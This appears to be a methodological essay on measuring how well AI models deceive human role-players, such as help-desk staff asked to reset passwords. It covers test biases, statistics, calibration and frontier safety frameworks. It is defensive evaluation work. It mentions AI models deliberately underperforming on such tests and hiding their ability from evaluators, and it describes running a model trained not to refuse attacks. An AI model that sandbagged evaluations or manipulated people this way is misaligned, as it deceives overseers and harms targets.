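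Even within one experiment, a small change to the approach can greatly alter the result. The most effective call in Arizona possibly tricked 31 people out of 300, and the least effective tricked one. An evaluator who matched the population, the channel and the measure of success could still choose a pretext thirty times more or less effective than the one used in the field.

Field rates can be distorted too. The human-resources department at Arizona State refused to let the researchers use its name, which a criminal could have used without permission, so they invented a "W-2 Administration", after an American tax form. Some of the people who keyed in digits admitted that they had made them up, but the researchers could not check the digits because, for ethical reasons, they had not recorded them. Many of the targets were university employees, whose job isn't to verify callers. Help-desk staff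 do this every day, and might be better at it or more tired of it.

### Two errors in opposite directions

Role-players differ from genuine targets in two main ways that affect the compliance rate in opposite directions. Role-players have nothing personal at risk, which lowers their resistance, as the banking experiment and the evidence on hypothetical bias suggest. But they also know they are in a test, which raises their resistance. In the experiment by Parsons and colleagues, people who knew that the study concerned phishing were better at spotting it.

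Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz discuss a clear case of the second error. A company asked the public to sort phishing emails from legitimate ones. People identified 83% of the phishing emails but only 52% of the legitimate ones, and the company concluded that people assume an email is fake when in doubt. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz thought the result showed only that people become suspicious when they know someone is testing them.

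The field experiments suggest how large this error may be for trained players. At Twente, a warning seemed to protect people a week later but not two weeks later. At the ministry, where the last of three emails about phishing had arrived 12 days before the attack, the effect was about 6 points. Real employees have usually gone some time without security training. Players have often had theirs that morning, so they are an even more extreme case than the Twente employees who had just received the leaflet.

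The two errors could cancel out, but an evaluator would have no way to know, even with the transcripts. Suppose that 40% of genuine help-desk workers would reset the password. If the lack of risk adds 20 percentage points and awareness of the test removes 20, role-players will also comply 40% of the time. If awareness removes only 5 points, they will comply 55% of the time.

No study has measured both errors in the same people, so the following judgements about each part are inferences from the evidence in this section and from what each part requires. They assume that the player's wariness comes from an ordinary brief and that the evaluator hasn't used payments or many honest callers to correct for either error.

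| Part | Error likely to dominate | Likely effect on the compliance rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help-desk worker, trained player | Awareness of the test | Too low |
| Help-desk worker, volunteer with a short, mild brief | Absence of risk | Too high |
| Supplier of ordinary goods | Awareness of the test | Too low |
| Supplier of restricted goods | Unclear | Could be either |
| Recruit for an innocent, properly paid errand | Neither is strong | Roughly right |
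| Recruit for a suspicious errand | Absence of risk | Too high |
| Victim of a short scam | Absence of risk | Too high |
| Victim of a long scam | Awareness of the test | Too low |

How readily help-desk role-players disclose information depends on their training. A trained player has just learned the identity checks, expects callers to try to get round them, and loses nothing by insisting on them. A volunteer who has only read a page about being professional and helpful lacks this preparation and has no job to lose. This may be why the mildest brief in Lisbon led to such a high rate of disclosure.

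A real seller of office chairs faces little risk, so the test mainly adds suspicion, and a role-player who acts on that suspicion loses no commission. The comparison is harder to judge when the request is for a radioactive source. The role-player does not risk prosecution, but the request reveals what the test is about, and most people would become careful at once.

A role-player recruited for an innocent errand hardly has to act if the pay is real, and has little reason to be suspicious. If the errand looks criminal, the role-player can assume that the evaluator wouldn't let anyone commit a crime, and may go along with it, as Orne's participants did when asked to do pointless sums.

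The judgement about short scams is the least certain in the table. The closest evidence comes from the banking customers, who were more careful with their own accounts, but nobody was trying to frighten them. If the AI relies mainly on panic, which role-players have no reason to feel, their rate could be too low after all.

In a long scam, the role-player lacks the affection that makes a real victim pay, and probably knows how such scams usually go. Someone playing the woman in love with Daniel will recognise his hospital bill as a scam when it arrives. To play the part faithfully, she has to act as if she hadn't, which will be harder the more she knows about romance scams.

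## What a score from role-players can support

If 40% of role-players reset a password for a new AI model, the rate among real help-desk workers could be higher or lower. Role-players have nothing at risk and know about the test, and these two differences bias their rate in opposite directions. An evaluator can learn more by having other attackers ask the same players for the same thing. If a skilled human persuades 20% of them and last year's model persuades 25%, the new model is probably the best of the three at this task, even though none of these rates is a reliable estimate for real workers.

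### Whom to compare the AI with

Testing a skilled human attacker on the same players shows whether anyone can deceive them. If someone who tests help desks for a living also fails, the AI's failure is uninformative. The human needs to be an expert, unlike the partners in the romance-scam experiment, and to have the same information, time limit and text channel as the AI.

Comparing the new model with an earlier one, ideally one that is already public, shows whether the new model succeeds more often. The evaluator should run both models with the same players instead of reusing the earlier model's score, because rewording the brief can change the success rate more than switching models does.

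The third comparison is a plain request. The caller asks for the reset, admits to having no staff number and offers no false story. Some players will agree anyway, because they are helpful or bored, and only compliance above the rate at which they do is due to deception or pressure. Ideally the AI makes the plain request too, because using a human caller would mix the effect of the deception with the effect of talking to a machine.

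The choice of comparison can change how dangerous an AI looks. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The participants acted as themselves. Some talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro, which tried to steer them towards one policy, investment or food supplement. Others read cards that also argued for one side. The AI had the least effect in the health experiments, possibly in part because the cards there, which appeared as reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive.

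The researchers also told the AI to use manipulative tactics in one version of the test, and in another gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use them and 8.8% when it was not, but the two versions were about equally successful. Counting manipulative tactics in a transcript is therefore a poor substitute for recording what the target did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, although the AI may have used them more on people who were already resisting.

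### When the difference survives

Comparisons between attackers are easiest to follow in odds, the number of successes for each failure. A 50% success rate is odds of 1, and a 70% rate is odds of 70/30, or 2.33. Suppose that role-play multiplies every attacker's odds by the same unknown number, c. Then

(c × AI's odds) / (c × human's odds) = AI's odds / human's odds.

The bias cancels when two attackers are compared, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how large it is. The ratio of their compliance rates is the same with role-players as it would be with real staff, even if both rates are badly wrong.

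The ratio may still be hard to detect. In the table, the AI's odds are always 2.33 times the human's, but the players range from very strict to very lenient. The last column shows how many conversations each attacker would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if every conversation had a different player.

| Players | Human succeeds | AI succeeds | Conversations needed per attacker |
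| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly all refuse | 2.4% | 5.5% | about 630 |
| Mixed | 50% | 70% | about 90 |
| Nearly all yield | 91% | 96% | about 390 |

The top row shows a floor effect and the bottom row a ceiling effect. A test with 100 conversations per attacker would usually miss the difference in both rows, and a careless evaluator would report that the AI is no better than the human. To avoid this, the evaluator can try out the human attacker first and adjust the brief or the payments until roughly half the players comply. This makes the absolute rate even less realistic, but the comparison doesn't require a realistic rate. The adjustments have to stop before the AI's first call, or the evaluator could tune the brief to get a preferred result.

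The bias doesn't cancel out if players treat an AI differently from a human. Players who recognise an AI, as most in Lisbon said they did, may assume the study is about it and play along, whereas a real employee might hang up on a machine. Suppose the AI and the human would each succeed with 20% of genuine staff (odds of 0.25). If role-play multiplies the human's odds by 4 and the AI's by 9.3, the human will succeed with 50% of players and the AI with 70%, a gap due entirely to the role-play.

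Hiding who is calling reduces this risk. Comparing two AI models is also safer than comparing an AI with a human, because players are more likely to react to both models in the same way. Even then, one model may rely on a tactic that role-play weakens. For example, a model that frightens people about their savings loses more of its effect than one that sounds official, because the players have no savings at stake.

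### Eight players are not 200 people

Holding 25 conversations with one player provides less information than holding 25 with different players, since a trusting player tends to be trusting every time. This matters because trained players are expensive, so an evaluator will be tempted to hire a few and use them many times. The within-player correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two conversations with the same player are than two with different players. It ranges from 0, where a repeat conversation is as informative as one with a new player, to 1, where each player always does the same thing and repeat conversations add no information.

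The design effect is the factor by which this repetition inflates the variance of the compliance rate. With m conversations per player,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

If 8 players each have 25 conversations, and the correlation between conversations with the same player is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8. The 200 conversations then provide as much information as 200 / 5.8, or about 34, independent ones. If 40% of the conversations end in a password reset, an evaluator who ignores the repetition will report a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points, when it should be at least 16.

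| Players × conversations each | Design effect | Equivalent independent conversations | Margin of error on a 40% rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 × 25 | 5.8 | 34 | ±16 points |
| 20 × 10 | 2.8 | 71 | ±11 points |
| 40 × 5 | 1.8 | 111 | ±9 points |
| 100 × 2 | 1.2 | 167 | ±7 points |

More conversations with the same eight people hardly help. Even a thousand with each person would give no more information than 40 independent conversations (8 / 0.2). The evaluator needs more players and fewer conversations with each.

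Using more players costs less than it seems to. If each player needs eight hours of training, as the pharmacy visitors in Jordan did, and each conversation lasts ten minutes, 8 players take about 97 paid hours and 40 players take about 353. The larger group takes 3.6 times the hours and provides 3.2 times the information. If the players are volunteers who only read a brief, there is little reason to use anyone more than a few times.

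The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. If it were 0.05, the same 200 conversations would be worth about 91 independent ones, and if it were 0.5, about 15. Evaluators should estimate the correlation from their own transcripts and publish it.

The analysis also has to take account of who the player was. A common choice is a mixed-effects logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × AI + u.

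Here p is the probability that the player complies, and AI is 1 if the caller was the AI and 0 if it was the human. Each player has their own u, which represents how readily they comply with any caller. The AI's advantage is b, and e^b is the odds ratio. The evaluator can add a similar term for each pretext, because conversations that use the same false story are also alike. With only eight players, however, the model can't reliably estimate how much players vary, and its margins of error may be too narrow.

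Repetition does much less harm to a comparison. If every player talks equally often to the AI and the human, a trusting player raises both rates, and subtracting one from the other cancels out the trust. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the gap is 0.8 times what it would be with separate people, so the same 200 conversations give about as precise an estimate as 250 with separate people. That holds only if the AI's advantage is about the same with every player. If two of the eight trust machines and the rest don't, the evaluator again needs more players to find out what is typical.

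### Predicting the rate for real staff

Some decisions depend on the absolute success rate. A company that wants to know whether its help desk can withstand an AI learns little from the fact that the AI is better than last year's model. To estimate the absolute rate, the evaluator needs a calibration study that tries the same approach on role-players and genuine targets. The testers that companies already hire can make most of the calls, which keeps the AI away from real systems.

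Suppose a human caller succeeds with 50% of role-players but 20% of real staff, and the AI succeeds with 70% of role-players. Nobody has tried the AI on staff, but there are two obvious ways to predict how often it would succeed with them.

The human's odds of success fall from 1 with players to 0.25 with staff. If the AI's odds also fall to a quarter, they go from 2.33 to 0.583, which is a success rate of 37% (0.583 / 1.583). The human's success rate falls from 50% with players to 20% with staff, which is 0.4 times as high. If the AI's success rate falls by the same factor, it goes from 70% to 28%.

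The choice between the two methods depends on why staff are harder to deceive. Scaling the odds makes sense if staff are more resistant by a fixed amount, which a good enough attacker can overcome. Scaling the rate makes sense if something stops 60% of otherwise successful attempts, however persuasive the caller is. For example, a supervisor might have to approve the reset, or the software might block it. In that case, even a perfect attacker can't succeed more than 40% of the time.

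| Success with players | Predicted for staff, scaling the odds | Predicted for staff, scaling the rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 6% | 8% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 37% | 28% |
| 90% | 69% | 36% |

Researchers can find out which assumption is closer to the truth by including a second human approach of a different strength in the calibration study. A weak approach would be useless, because the two predictions in the top row are nearly the same. An approach that works on 90% of players would separate the predictions clearly, and a few dozen calls to genuine staff might be enough. The truth could also lie between the two assumptions if the workplace has both warier people and a software block.

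The sample size may matter more than the choice of scaling method. If the 20% for genuine staff came from 10 successes in 50 calls, its 95% interval is about 11% to 33%. The prediction for the AI then ranges from 23% to 54% by scaling the odds, or from 16% to 46% by scaling the rate. These ranges don't include any uncertainty about the role-players.

Both methods also assume that role-play distorts the results of an AI and a human equally. The only direct test is to have an AI call some real staff, with their employer's consent, through a closed relay and with a person ready to end the call.

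An evaluator also can't assume that a calibration for one workplace will hold for another. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the responses of people in India differed significantly from those of people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Those participants weren't role-players, but players and staff could easily differ between countries too. A new brief or payment scheme would also make the old calibration unreliable.

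### What evaluators should publish

Readers can't judge any of this from a compliance rate or an odds ratio alone. An odds ratio of 2, for example, could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 67%. The evaluator should publish the number of successes and conversations for each attacker, the number of players, and the following details.

| Item | What to publish | What readers could otherwise miss |
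| --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | The full text of every version | A rule that decided when players gave in |
| Pay | The fee, and any reward or penalty for leaks and for turning away genuine callers | Players who earned most by refusing everybody |
| Training | Its length, content and any feedback during the test | Players who learned to spot attacks |
| Knowledge | What players knew about the purpose, how often attackers called, and whether players recognised an AI | Suspicion that real staff would not have |
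| Refusals | How often the model declined to attack, separately from how often players said no | An unwilling model that looks unskilled |
| Exclusions | Every player and conversation left out, why, and the result with them included | Careless or cautious people missing from the sample |

Refusals by the model can easily distort the success rate. Suppose an evaluator plans 200 conversations. The model declines to attack in 40, the software fails in 10, and players reset the password in 60 of the remaining 150. The success rate is 30% of planned conversations but 40% of actual attacks. The 40% is closer to what a criminal could achieve after getting round the refusals, but it would be better to repeat the test with a version of the model trained not to refuse.

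A role-played test needs separate labels for full execution of a harmful task, partial execution, outright refusal, and technical failures that make a run impossible to judge. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used these labels in tests of whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak data, though those tests had no human targets.

The European Union's code of practice for developers of the most advanced models already calls for some of this information. The code, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to tell the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and how the scores compare across versions of the model and, where these apply, with human baselines. They must also include at least five randomly chosen samples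 of inputs and outputs. For external validity, meaning how well results carry over to the outside world, the code suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. A role-played test differs in most of the ways listed in the table. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

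### Using the score in a safety decision

The code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. This risk mainly concerns AI that influences large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A single help-desk worker is neither, so a help-desk test may be more relevant to cyber offence, another of the four. Developers must define measurable levels of risk, and may release a model only if they judge the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin. They can choose the test, and the code's examples include simulations and studies with people.

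Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one level for harmful manipulation, which the company calls exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that it could add severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. The company also sets an alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model reaches that level.

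Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how this worked under an earlier version of the framework. In a study with 610 people, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than written cards did on most measures. It did not differ significantly from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results were far below the alert threshold, so the company concluded that the model had not reached the level.

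A threshold based on a comparison is sensible because the bias distorts a comparison less than an absolute rate. But "no significant difference" doesn't mean that two models are equally persuasive. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the study would often have failed to detect a gap of less than about ten percentage points with success rates near 50%.

Low scores need the most caution. Suppose an AI succeeds in 10 of 200 conversations (5%) with eight trained players, and the developer's limit is success with 20% of genuine staff. With a design effect of 5.8, the 95% interval reaches about 18%. Trained help-desk players are also probably stricter than real staff. If the AI's odds of success were twice as high with real staff, the top of the interval would rise from 18% to 30%, so the developer couldn't rule out that the model is over the limit. In such cases, Google DeepMind's policy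 is to label the model as possibly having reached the level and to apply protections accordingly.

The model may also have performed below its ability. The code requires developers to try to bring out a model's full abilities, at least as well as the relevant criminals could, and to guard against deliberate underperformance. Developers must also give evaluators enough support to find software faults and refusals that artificially lower the score. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Tests of persuasion need the same check, particularly because a model that hides its ability from the evaluator is using the skill being tested.

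A low score is more reassuring if a skilled human succeeded with 45% of the same players, the AI had every advantage a criminal could give it, and there were enough players for a narrow confidence interval. The developer can then say that the AI is much worse than a skilled human at this task. The AI may still be unsafe if it can make many more calls. An AI that makes 1,000 calls a day and succeeds 5% of the time breaks into 50 accounts, while a human who makes 20 calls a day and succeeds half the time breaks into 10.

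When the score is high, the developer should first compare it with the success rate of the plain request. If the AI succeeds with 70% of players but the plain request succeeds with 65%, the players were giving in to almost anyone, and the evaluator should repeat the test with a better brief. If the plain request succeeds with only 5%, the AI's deception clearly worked on these players, and the developer should assume that it could work on genuine staff until a calibration study suggests otherwise. Under the code, a developer who judges the risk unacceptable must add protections, restrict the model or withhold it, then reassess the risk.

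Developers still have a lot of discretion. Google DeepMind assesses a model more closely when it crosses the alert threshold, and may raise the threshold if it decides the model is still far from the dangerous level. That is reasonable if the threshold was too low. But any developer with a product to release will be tempted to dismiss a high score because the role-players had nothing to lose, even though that was equally true when it chose the test. To prevent this, the developer should write down before the first call which findings would justify discounting a high score, such as a high rate of compliance with the plain request or calibration data from genuine staff.
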